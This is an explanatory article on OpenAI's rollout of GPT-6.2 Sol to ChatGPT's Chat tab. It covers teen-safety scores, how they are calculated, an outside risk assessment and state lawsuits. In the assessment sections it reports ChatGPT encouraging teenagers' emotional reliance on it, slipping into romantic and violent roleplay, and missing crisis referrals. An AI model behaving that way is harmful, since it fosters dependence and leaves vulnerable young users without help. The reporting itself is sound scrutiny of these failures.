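# The rollout of GPT-6.2 Sol to ChatGPT's Chat tab and its safety results

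## ChatGPT's chat models and teen protections before October 2026

GPT-6.2 Sol is a large language model from OpenAI, the American company that runs the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on November 17, 2026 for office work, programming and outside developers, and later that month gave paying ChatGPT users a version tuned for ordinary conversation. OpenAI reported that this version understands images better, follows the company's safety policies more closely in difficult conversations, is more resistant to attacks and protects teenagers better. These claims are based on OpenAI's own tests, and most of the results compare the version with an earlier chat model. Readers need to know which models ChatGPT ran before, how it treats teenagers' accounts and how OpenAI calculates safety scores to interpret the results.

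### Chat, Work and Codex, and the names of the models

ChatGPT took its present shape on July 9, 2026, when OpenAI introduced Work in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). Work is an agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps using other software. It can spend hours on a project and produce a finished spreadsheet or slide deck. On the same day, OpenAI merged Codex, its agent for programmers, into the ChatGPT desktop app. The older question-and-answer product became the Chat tab, which OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Work and Codex* describes as the place for quick conversational help and everyday questions.

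The number in a model's name gives its generation and the word gives its rank within that generation, but the ranks have changed. In the GPT-5.6 family, which OpenAI released in July, Sol was the flagship, Terra was a cheaper model, and Luna was the fastest and cheapest. By the autumn, the next generation had a new top model, Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes these models as faster and more affordable than Astra, for work that does not need its full depth.

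One name can also cover several versions of a model, because a developer can train a copy of a finished model further for a particular use, for example to give shorter answers or to handle a distressed user differently. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol in August and put the new version only in the Chat tab, leaving the old one in Work and Codex. Both are called GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for the August update, labels them "July" and "August". Chat again differed from Work and Codex in November, when users could at first choose GPT-6.2 Sol in those two while Chat kept its existing models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

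A safety score therefore applies only to the version that was tested, so the July results for GPT-5.6 Sol do not describe the model that subscribers were chatting with in August.

### The update of August 6

Until August the everyday model in the Chat tab was GPT-5.5 Instant. Users could switch to a separate Thinking mode, in which the model worked through a problem in intermediate text before replying. This took longer but often gave a better answer. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an update that put a retuned GPT-5.6 Sol behind both modes for Plus and Pro subscribers. A slider now sets how much the model thinks before each answer. Users on the Free and low-cost Go plans got GPT-5.6 Luna as their default, with a Think button for harder questions. From the following week their text chats had no usage limit, though limits on file uploads and images remained.

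OpenAI retuned the models mainly to improve their style and accuracy. It wanted them to answer more directly, use less formatting and correct users when agreeing would not help. On an internal set of financial, medical and legal questions, Sol gave responses with at least one factual error 68% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant did, and Luna gave them 62% less often.

OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest thinking setting, because most use happens there, and its tests of dangerous capabilities at the highest. The safety tables therefore do not cover the model's behavior when a subscriber moves the slider up.

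### ChatGPT for Teens

Twelve days later, OpenAI introduced a package for users aged 13 to 17, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI applies it automatically to users who state an age in that range or whom its software estimates to be under 18.

OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages in January. According to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a separate model considers how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how use changes over time and what age the owner gave. A later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists general topics of conversation. The estimate can override the date of birth entered at sign-up, and it can change, so an adult's old account may be moved to the teen version. The adult can reverse this by verifying their age through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both.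 OpenAI acknowledges that the prediction makes mistakes and says it defaults to the safer experience when it is unsure of someone's age.

There is no separate teen model. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT for Teens*, describes the product as the same ChatGPT with added protections and tools. Teen scores therefore measure the same Sol or Luna that adults use, against stricter rules. OpenAI trained the August models with extra safety data so that, with teenagers, they do not engage in romantic roleplay, encourage dangerous challenges or offer themselves as a substitute for real relationships. The thresholds are also tighter for sexual content, graphic violence, eating disorders and age-restricted goods. If a teenager seems to need support, the model should direct them to a parent, teacher, counsellor or other trusted person. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, go further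 for teenagers. OpenAI says that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

The package also includes features outside the model. Study mode gives hints and questions instead of ready answers, and the app suggests it when a teenager seems to be looking for a shortcut through homework. The app shows reminders to take a break and warnings before some image uploads.

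Parents can change a teenager's ChatGPT settings only if they link their account to the teenager's. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, they can then block ChatGPT during "quiet hours", schedule study mode, and switch off voice, image generation, memory or the use of the teenager's chats for training. The filter for sensitive content is on by default, but so are image generation and training on chats, and quiet hours are off until someone sets them. Parents cannot read conversations. They may receive an alert when trained reviewers see a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating, but the eating-disorder alerts cover only the Chat tab. A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, though the parent is notified.

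The fullest outside test of these protections is the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* by the Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media for families. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch, and in October they rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay in the tests, but the alerts to parents mostly failed. When testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, no parent account received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts where such conversations had gone on for weeks. After the launch, ChatGPT also failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought were warranted.

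Age prediction did no better. Test accounts registered to adults never moved into the teen version, even after the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The accounts were only days old, so the system had little of the history it relies on. But OpenAI says it falls back on the safer version in that situation, so the lack of history does not easily explain the result. The institute gets some of its funding from the AI industry, including makers of products it reviews, and says it keeps full control of its findings.

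### How OpenAI computes a safety score

OpenAI publishes its own results in system cards, documents released with a model that report its safety tests. Most of the scores in them are produced the same way.

OpenAI first assembles test conversations for each subject, such as self-harm or extremism. It models those in the main tests on difficult examples from real use, and says it built the sets around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. The model under test then writes the next reply in each conversation, without the outer filters that surround it in ChatGPT, so the score measures the model alone. A second language model, the grader, checks whether the reply contains anything that the relevant written policy forbids. OpenAI described this use of grading models in a 2025 addendum to its GPT-5 system card. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences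 for teens* (2026) came with a public example of written rules that a model can apply, a set of teen-safety policies written as instructions for a classifying model. The score, which OpenAI calls "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that pass. A plainer name for it is "policy compliance".

In an invented example, OpenAI tests the old and new models on the same 100 conversations, in which a teenager asks for help with an extreme diet. The grader finds that 80 of the old model's answers follow the policy and 20 break it, for instance by setting out a plan for a week without food, so the old model scores 0.80. The new model passes 86 and scores 0.86.

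A flat refusal would also pass because it contains nothing forbidden, so this measure doesn't show whether an answer is helpful. The next card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on "safe completions", which are responses that help as far as the policy allows.

Some tests replace the fixed conversation with a simulated user who reacts to what the model writes and keeps pushing. The score is then the share of all the model's replies that comply with the policy. If every conversation had ten replies and exactly one broke the policy, the score would be 0.90 even though every conversation contained a violation.

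Is the invented rise from 0.80 to 0.86 real progress? It might be luck, since another 100 conversations of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores. A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large, by convention less than 5% of the time. For two scores p₁ and p₂ from n separate conversations each, the typical size of a chance difference (the standard error) is

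√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

which comes to about 0.053 here. A significant difference has to be roughly twice that, or more than 10 points, and 6 points falls short. With 1,000 conversations the bar drops to about 3 points and the same rise would clear it. (When both models answer the same conversations, a paired test can detect smaller differences.)

In the August card, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.906 on extremism against 0.943 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, and OpenAI treated the two as comparable. Scores fell significantly on gore (from 0.827 to 0.765), sexual content (from 0.970 to 0.914) and self-harm with simulated users (from 0.967 to 0.901). OpenAI released the model anyway. It pointed to an extra filter for graphic sexual content, and said that experiments with live users had shown no increase in bad responses on self-harm. It did not yet know why the simulated and live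 results differed.

The same card contained OpenAI's first scores for users under 18:

| Test category, users under 18 | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
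| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |

OpenAI says it observed no statistically significant differences in this group, which is odd because the score on eating disorders rose 17 points. By the formula above, a rise that large would be statistically insignificant only if the test used fewer than about 50 separate conversations. Yet scores as close as 0.808 and 0.810 suggest several hundred graded answers. Perhaps many of the answers came from the same few conversations, or OpenAI meant only that nothing had become significantly worse.

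Sol's score of 0.808 for teenagers' conversations about food means that it failed about one in five conversations in a test set that OpenAI had filled with hard cases. OpenAI warns against reading the scores as rates in daily use. It also warns against comparing scores across system cards, because the policies, graders and test sets change. Comparing columns within one table is safer.

Estimates for ordinary use are very different. In its system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI weighted its test to match real conversations and estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy, which is about one violation per 2,100 outputs. OpenAI says ChatGPT has a billion weekly users. If each received one answer at that violation rate, about 466,000 answers a week would violate the policy before any filtering.

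## The October 2026 release of GPT-6 in Chat and its lower teen-safety scores

OpenAI replaced the August chat models after two months. It had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September, and says it trained them with methods similar to those used for Astra. On October 7 it began giving paying ChatGPT users a version of GPT-6 Sol tuned for conversation, and on October 8 it began giving Free and Go users a tuned GPT-6 Luna. The tuned models could build more visual responses, as Moon reported in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (2026). Together they are GPT-6 in Chat, which OpenAI used as the baseline for its comparisons in November.

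Teenagers also got the new models. A 15-year-old on the Free plan moved from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna, and one on Plus moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol.

### What the tests for users under 18 measure

OpenAI's six categories of test for users under 18 work like its main tests, except that the grader applies the teen version of the policy. For example, an adult who asks for help choosing a first bottle of whisky should get recommendations, but the same answer would fail if the user were 15. In some of the conversations, the user is trying to get a harmful answer.

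OpenAI lists the categories in its August card without printing the grader's rules for each one. The company's other rules for teenagers, including the under-18 part of its Model Spec, give a fair idea of what a failing answer would contain:

| Category | What OpenAI's rules for teenagers restrict |
|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | Help with getting goods or services that are off limits to minors; encouragement of dangerous challenges |
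| Sexual content | Sexual material, and romantic or sexual roleplay even when it is not explicit |
| Eating disorders | Support for disordered eating; promotion of extreme beauty standards |
| Emotional reliance | Suggestions that the model has feelings for the user or can replace real relationships |
| Self-harm | Help with self-harm or with hiding its signs from a caregiver |
| Gore | Graphic violence, and possibly first-person violent roleplay, which the Model Spec bars even when it is not graphic |

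One flirtatious line lowers the sexual content score as much as an explicit scene does, so a drop in the score does not measure how severe the additional failures were. Some failing replies would also never reach a teenager, because OpenAI further restricts sexual content and gore in ChatGPT for users it believes may be under 18.

In the October card, OpenAI renamed this group of tests from "Disallowed Content for Users Under-18" to "Safe Completions for Users Under 18". The new title puts more emphasis on helping within the rules, but the scoring method may not have changed.

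### The fall in Luna's scores

According to press coverage of the October card, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.904 on sexual content with users under 18, compared with 0.984 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The coverage also reports statistically significant drops in other categories, including emotional reliance.

The share of failing replies on sexual content rose sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.6%. By the formula for chance differences given earlier, a change this large is significant if the test has more than about 60 separate conversations, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

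A change in the test is harder to rule out, since OpenAI revises its tests between system cards. GPT-5.6 Luna's score of 0.984 is the same as in the August card. OpenAI may have rerun the old model on an unchanged test and got the same result. But if OpenAI carried the figure over from August, a stricter test could account for part of the fall.

GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.888 on sexual content in its original version, 0.958 after an update in May and 0.962 after another in June. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.904, close to the original GPT-5.5 Instant, so most of the improvement since then had been lost. The May update raised the score by seven points without a new model generation, so a fall of eight points is probably not very hard to reverse.

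The emotional reliance score had hardly changed over several releases. The original GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.927, the same as GPT-5.6 Luna in August. Any significant fall in October therefore took the score below its earlier level, instead of only undoing a recent improvement.

The 0.904 is Luna's score, so it applies to teenagers on the Free and Go plans. Sol and Luna scored about one point apart on sexual content in August, but tuning a new generation for conversation may not affect both models equally. GPT-6.2 in Chat is a version of Sol, so it should be compared with GPT-6 Sol. Where GPT-6 scored lower than its predecessor, a gain in November may partly reverse the October drop.

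### An outside test of the whole product

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT as a teenager would use it, with its filters, alerts and account settings in place. It published its "Unacceptable Risk" rating on October 7, the day GPT-6 began to reach the Chat tab. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) covered the assessment that day, and *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported failures in "five key areas" the next day. In its own summary, the institute criticises the parental alerts, the handling of crises, the chatbot's friend-like manner, Study mode and age prediction.

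None of the testing involved GPT-6. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran its first round from July 13 to August 17 and its second from August 25 to September 28, and ChatGPT for Teens launched between the two. The institute does not name the models it tested, but going by OpenAI's release dates, paid accounts would have used GPT-5.5 Instant for most of the first round. In the second, paid accounts would have used GPT-5.6 Sol and free accounts GPT-5.6 Luna.

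The institute treated the launch as a natural experiment and repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts. But the teen features and the new model arrived within two weeks of each other, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot separate their effects when comparing the rounds.

#### Responses to teenagers in crisis

The largest part of the assessment used 390 prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. Testers then sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds with a linked parent, and recorded what each reply offered. For the 201 prompts the results were:

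| What the reply contained | Before the teen launch | After the teen launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of the three above | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

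The finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four crisis referrals comes from the fourth row. ChatGPT had already missed 23% before the launch and missed 26% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance with 201 prompts. The falls in hotlines and urgent language and the rise in advice to involve an adult are larger and harder to attribute to chance.

The averages also hide big differences between topics. On depression, the share of replies with a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. On suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%, though the share with any resource stayed at 88%. No replies about eating disorders included a hotline in either round, but the share with some resource rose from 78% to 83%. On substance use, the share with a hotline rose from 4% to 58%. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in 27 of 30 replies about ADHD, where the psychiatrists thought none was necessary.

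Replies became about half as long after the launch, but on the matched mental-health prompts their reading level rose from eighth grade to roughly tenth grade by a standard readability formula. Before the launch, nearly every reply to a serious prompt contained a follow-up question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards only 13% did. One tester wrote that a cut would not stay closed and asked only how to bandage it, and a clinician would want to ask more in that case. OpenAI had retuned its August models to answer more directly, which may explain the drop in questions better than the teen features do.

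The institute's reviewers nevertheless thought much of the advice was clinically sound. ChatGPT refused to give a 13-year-old a minimum calorie target, would not help her hide body-checking from her mother, and recognised near-fainting and a fluttering heartbeat after purging as signs of physical danger. Across the tests, it did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

OpenAI's own results for the same period look better. Its under-18 score on self-harm rose from 0.977 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 0.987 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the institute found fewer hotlines in replies on suicide and self-harm. The two results are compatible because OpenAI's grader looks only for forbidden content, whereas the institute's testers also looked for missing help. The 0.987 score therefore doesn't measure how often teenagers in crisis would be directed to help.

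The institute's own standard requires a crisis referral in at least 95% of the cases that warrant one, for each of five severe harms. ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating, and falling short on any one of these is enough for the lowest safety rating. The institute did not measure how often its testers agreed with one another, and all the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area.

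#### Friend-like language and roleplay

The institute also sent 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up from the accounts of a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Most replies after the launch were functionally the same as before. ChatGPT named a favourite colour and told one tester that "curiosity is my closest equivalent to a hobby". When a tester wrote that friends were worried about how much time they spent with the chatbot, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the problem was an aggressive brother or a stranger online, but rarely when it was attachment to ChatGPT.

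Neither the institute's findings nor OpenAI's emotional-reliance scores show an improvement between the summer's models, but they differ on how common the problem is. OpenAI's models passed more than 90% of a deliberately difficult test, while the institute found language suggesting feelings or constant availability throughout its conversations. OpenAI's grader probably passes a good deal of casual warmth that the institute counts as a failure. Whether naming a favourite colour breaks the Model Spec's rule against suggesting personal feelings for a teenager is a matter of judgement.

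ChatGPT did better on sexual content. It refused explicit roleplay in both rounds, but was less reliable at recognizing roleplay that only implied a relationship. When asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered in the role of a partner. It also handled violent roleplay inconsistently. In one case it declined to act out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, then began the scene in the next sentence.

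These results predate GPT-6 Luna's lower score. They show that the product's refusals held up against obvious requests in September, when the underlying model scored 0.971 or 0.984. The institute has no comparable test of the October model.

#### Alerts, study tools and age prediction

Testers posed as four teenagers in crisis on the newly linked accounts that produced no alerts to parents. One was a 14-year-old who asked for a plan to end her life, and another was a 17-year-old who described fainting while restricting food. The sessions lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and OpenAI aims to send an alert within an hour.

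After reviewing a draft of the assessment, OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it later added this to a help page. The institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion but does not say how many accounts were in each group. OpenAI's explanation weakens the result, since some accounts could not have produced an alert whatever the tester wrote. The delay also leaves a gap in the protection, because a parent who links an account during a crisis gets no alerts for the first few hours.

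The accounts in the longer crisis tests produced four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of testing on the topic. The institute infers that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations, but those accounts had also been linked for much longer, so its data do not clearly separate the two explanations. Neither alert after the launch gave the time of the conversation or was repeated as the crisis conversations went on.

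Other features were easy to get around:

- **Study Hours**, the parent's schedule for Study mode, work by adding "@study" to each message. A teenager can delete the word, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment in the tests.
- **Homework reminders** appeared in 91% of runs with Study mode off, but ChatGPT still did the homework in all 80 runs, up from about 80% of runs before the launch.
- **Quiet Hours** did block the app, but a teenager could escape them by changing the time zone on the device.
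- **Break reminders** appeared twice in nearly 2,000 prompts. Both came in single chats of more than 150 messages, and testers who spread almost 400 prompts over several chats in three hours saw none.

To test age prediction, testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They claimed to be 13 and wrote about middle-school homework, locker combinations and needing a parent's permission, but none of this moved the accounts into the teen version.

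The Youth AI Safety Institute called on OpenAI to pause marketing ChatGPT for Teens and keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that its protections work. It also asked OpenAI to give outside researchers access before and after each release. That access would be especially useful for the October change. A new model can improve or worsen referrals and friend-like language, but it does not by itself fix alerts, Study Hours or age prediction, which are separate from the model.

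### Eight states sue OpenAI

On October 14, a week after the assessment, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI over the product's safety, each in their own state's courts. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can enforce its consumer protection laws.

The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. They say the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and in some cases encourage users to harm themselves or others, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports the allegation that ChatGPT helped users plan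 violent attacks, including mass shootings.

The states allege that OpenAI misled consumers about these dangers and did not adequately disclose the risks it knew of. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works. Some also make a demand that goes well beyond teen safety, asking for limits on developing AI models that improve themselves unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

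OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model behaviour. It conceded that no system is perfect and promised more safeguards. It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry rather than just one company.

The parental controls and break reminders OpenAI cites do exist, but the institute had just reported that alerts were unreliable and break reminders very rare. A list of features is therefore weak evidence of safety without data on how often each one works. The institute credits OpenAI for its under-18 rules and for committing to publish under-18 test scores, but notes that the company has published no such data. These findings do not prove the states' case, which also covers adults and depends on what OpenAI knew and told its customers.

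The suits have narrower political support than the number of states might suggest. Xinhua describes the action as bipartisan, but Newsroom America reports that every suing state except Arizona has a Republican attorney general, and that 42 attorneys general joined the litigation against Meta in 2023. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, and the Canadian province of British Columbia followed in September. OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits. The Meta litigation gives some idea of what may be at stake. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the states turned to OpenAI.

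OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29 and published *Community safety report and new protections for teens* on October 30. Both came after the October system card and the institute's tests, so neither the scores nor the "Unacceptable Risk" rating reflects them.

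## The November rollout and the gains in image understanding

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026, about six weeks after GPT-6 reached the Chat tab. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI describes Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient, versatile model for everyday work. Both were released in Work, Codex and the API, through which outside developers pay to use OpenAI's models in their own software. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), users on the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans could use both models in Work and Codex from the first day.

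Sol costs developers a quarter as much as Astra. OpenAI charges by the token, a short piece of text, often part of a word. Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, compared with $8 and $40 for Astra. A question of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 500 costs 0.7 cents with Sol and 2.8 cents with Astra. The price difference probably helps explain why OpenAI builds its everyday chat model on Sol.

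The launch results that Rojas reports cover professional work and programming. For example, Sol nearly matched Astra on one measure in FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark built by the company Cognition. These results are for Sol before OpenAI tuned it for conversation.

### From Work to the Chat tab

The Chat tab kept its older models for six more days. OpenAI began giving subscribers the tuned version, GPT-6.2 in Chat, on Monday, November 23, in the United States. Much of the coverage is dated November 24 because of time zones. Levytam's *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (2026) reported the rollout at 00:09 UTC on the 24th, still the afternoon of the 23rd in San Francisco. In China, 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.2 Sol登陆ChatGPT，GPT-5.6系列将于12月23日退役* (2026) appeared on the morning of the 24th and gives the start date as November 23, local time.

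The Chat tab went from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol, skipping GPT-6.1. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6.1 Sol began reaching Work and Codex on September 29, with improvements in programming, computer use and professional work. The Chat tab got GPT-6 Sol a week later. The gains OpenAI reported in November compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so they cover two version updates. Someone who had been using GPT-6.1 Sol in Work might see a smaller change.

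### Who received it

The rollout covered Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers worldwide, though Enterprise users may have needed an administrator to enable the model first. In October, Enterprise users could use GPT-6 in Chat only if their administrator's settings allowed it. For GPT-6.1 Sol in Work and Codex, the owner of an Enterprise workspace could enable the model for everyone or only for certain roles. If OpenAI kept those rules in November, employees at the same company could have had access to different models in Chat.

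The rollout did not include Free and Go users. In October they had waited only a day longer than users on other plans for GPT-6, but this time the wait was longer. On November 29, six days into the rollout, *GPT-6.2 사진 이해 점수 71.7%* (송, 2026), an article on the South Korean site WikiTree, still listed only the same four plans. Free and Go were probably left out because they run on Luna, and the November 17 launch included no GPT-6.2 Luna. Teenagers on those plans therefore stayed on GPT-6 Luna, whose teen-safety scores had fallen in October.

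OpenAI will also remove GPT-5.6 Sol from Chat, Work and Codex on December 23, and GPT-5.6 Terra from Work and Codex the same day. According to 新浪网, OpenAI says it usually retires models two generations behind the newest to free computing power. After that date, outside testers will be unable to compare GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 on the same questions in ChatGPT. That matters for anyone checking whether teen safety has recovered since the summer, because GPT-5.6 Sol was the chat model for most paying users from August to October.

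### The reported gains

OpenAI says it tuned GPT-6.2 in Chat for complex everyday requests, especially those with detailed instructions or a need to search the web. Press summaries of its announcement give four main results:

| Test | GPT-6 in Chat | GPT-6.2 in Chat | Gain in points | Fall in the failure rate | Questions needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image understanding | 47.4% | 71.7% | 24.3 | 46% | about 30 |
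| Following instructions on hard prompts | 62.5% | 78.1% | 15.6 | 42% | about 70 |
| Expert-level tasks, lowest thinking setting | 52% | 65% | 13 | 27% | about 110 |
| Web research, highest thinking setting | 54.4% | 64.5% | 10.1 | 22% | about 190 |

The last three columns are calculated from the scores. The failure rate is 100% minus the score, so the image failure rate fell from 52.6% to 28.3%, or by nearly half. The final column uses the earlier formula for chance differences to calculate how many separate questions a test would need for a gain of that size to be distinguishable from chance. If the graders gave partial credit, the test would need somewhat fewer questions.

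The image gain is the least likely to be due to chance, since even a small test would detect it. The gain in instruction scores is less certain. The scores would fit a test of just 32 prompts, of which GPT-6 passed 20 and GPT-6.2 passed 25, and a difference of five on a test that small could easily be chance. They would also fit many larger tests, on which the same gain would be less likely to be chance.

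The result on expert-level tasks comes from the lowest thinking setting, where most use happens, while the web research result applies to subscribers who choose the highest setting. Either gain may be larger or smaller at the other setting.

### What the model can now see in a photo

According to 新浪网, the new model is better at recognising text in photographs, the contents of labels and symbols on signs. These details are often small, and misreading one can make an otherwise sensible answer wrong.

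A traveller might photograph an unfamiliar washing machine and ask how to wash a wool jumper. The model has to read the words around the dial, recognise the symbols, identify where the pointer is, and combine these details with general knowledge about wool. If it mistakes the hot-wash symbol for the cold-wash one, its advice could ruin the jumper even if its general knowledge of laundry is sound. Better recognition of small details would make such answers more reliable even if the model's knowledge of laundry stayed the same.

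The score of 71.7% is harder to translate into everyday use because 송 doesn't describe the questions, the source of the images or the way OpenAI graded the answers. A test using photos that GPT-6 had already misread would tend to favor any successor. A test that requires one exact word from a label would also produce more failures than one that accepts a reasonable description of the whole scene. The score supports the claim that GPT-6.2 is better than GPT-6 at OpenAI's test, but it doesn't mean that the model will misread 28% of a user's photos.

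#### A journalist's test with personal photos

A writer for the technology site TechRadar checked whether the improvement was noticeable in ordinary use. *ChatGPT claims it's much better at understanding photos now* describes six challenges based on pictures from the writer's camera roll. The writer chose tasks that people often give ChatGPT, such as identifying plants, finding out about landmarks and working out the settings on a washing machine in a rented flat. The writer gave GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 the same pictures and questions and told them to rely on what was visible and not to search for more information. The writer then judged how accurately each model had read the picture and whether GPT-6.2's answer was more useful.

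송 recounts three of the challenges, which used four photos:

| Photo | What both models answered | What GPT-6.2 added |
|---|---|---|
| A trip to Cascais, Portugal | The correct town | A possible yellow-legged gull, and much more confidence |
| A rock arch at sunset in Biarritz, France | Portugal, which was wrong | The west coast of France as an alternative |
| A notice in a church in Whitby, England | The joke, the staff's weariness and the link to *Dracula* | Why the wording was funny, and a firmer identification of the church |
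| A family at Scarborough railway station, England, in 1964 | A press photo from about 1962, with a woman who might be an entertainer | The suggestion that two people on the platform were her parents |

The Cascais photo had no obvious landmark or readable place name. Both models worked out the location from a distinctive Portuguese stone pavement in the lower right corner. GPT-6.2 also picked out the gull's yellow legs and beak, but the writer found the two answers about equally useful.

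The Biarritz photo gave far fewer clues to its location. The models cleverly inferred from the sunset that the coast faced west, but Portugal and south-western France both have west-facing coasts. GPT-6.2 at least mentioned France, but it did not recognise the rock. The writer thought a person would have struggled too, and advised choosing photos with several small geographical clues. Based on the two pictures, the writer did not find GPT-6.2 noticeably more useful for identifying places.

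The church notice asked visitors to stop asking staff where Dracula's grave was. The writer had not told the models it was funny, but both identified the joke and connected it to Bram Stoker's novel. GPT-6.2 went slightly further by explaining the contrast between the supernatural subject and the dry, official wording.

Both models dated the black-and-white family photo by the hairstyles, handbags and railway carriage design, and their date was two years too early. Both correctly guessed that a newspaper had taken the picture. They also suggested that the woman leaning out of the train might be an entertainer. She was the writer's aunt, a dancer. Only GPT-6.2 suggested that the people on the platform were her parents, which was right.

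These results are consistent with OpenAI's score. GPT-6 got the main point of three of the four photos, so its successor had little room to improve. GPT-6 failed more than half of OpenAI's test, so those questions were evidently harder or tested different things. Only the church notice depended mainly on written text, and both models could read it, so the photos barely tested the labels and symbols that OpenAI singles out.

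Judging by these answers, someone who mostly asks about holiday pictures may not notice much change. One person judged the answers, and a model can answer the same question differently a second time, so small differences such as the remark about the gull may not recur.

GPT-6.2's more confident tone is also a mixed benefit. GPT-6.2 and GPT-6 were both right about Cascais, though GPT-6 sounded less sure. Confidence helps a user only if the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and four photos are too few to test that. The writer recommended treating ChatGPT's suggestions about family photos as leads to check, especially when no relative is left to confirm them.

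The writer also advised thinking about privacy before uploading personal pictures. The Cascais result is a reason to be careful about posting them elsewhere too, since anyone with access to either model could identify a town from a patch of pavement. OpenAI separately tests whether answers about images follow its safety policies.

### Instructions and web research

The instruction-following test uses particularly difficult prompts. According to 송, OpenAI says it aimed to improve performance on tasks where a response must meet several overlapping requirements throughout. For example, a request for a week of dinners might specify vegetarian food, no repeated dishes, no more than half an hour of cooking and a shopping list in grams. A model can easily follow all of these instructions at the start of the plan but miss one later.

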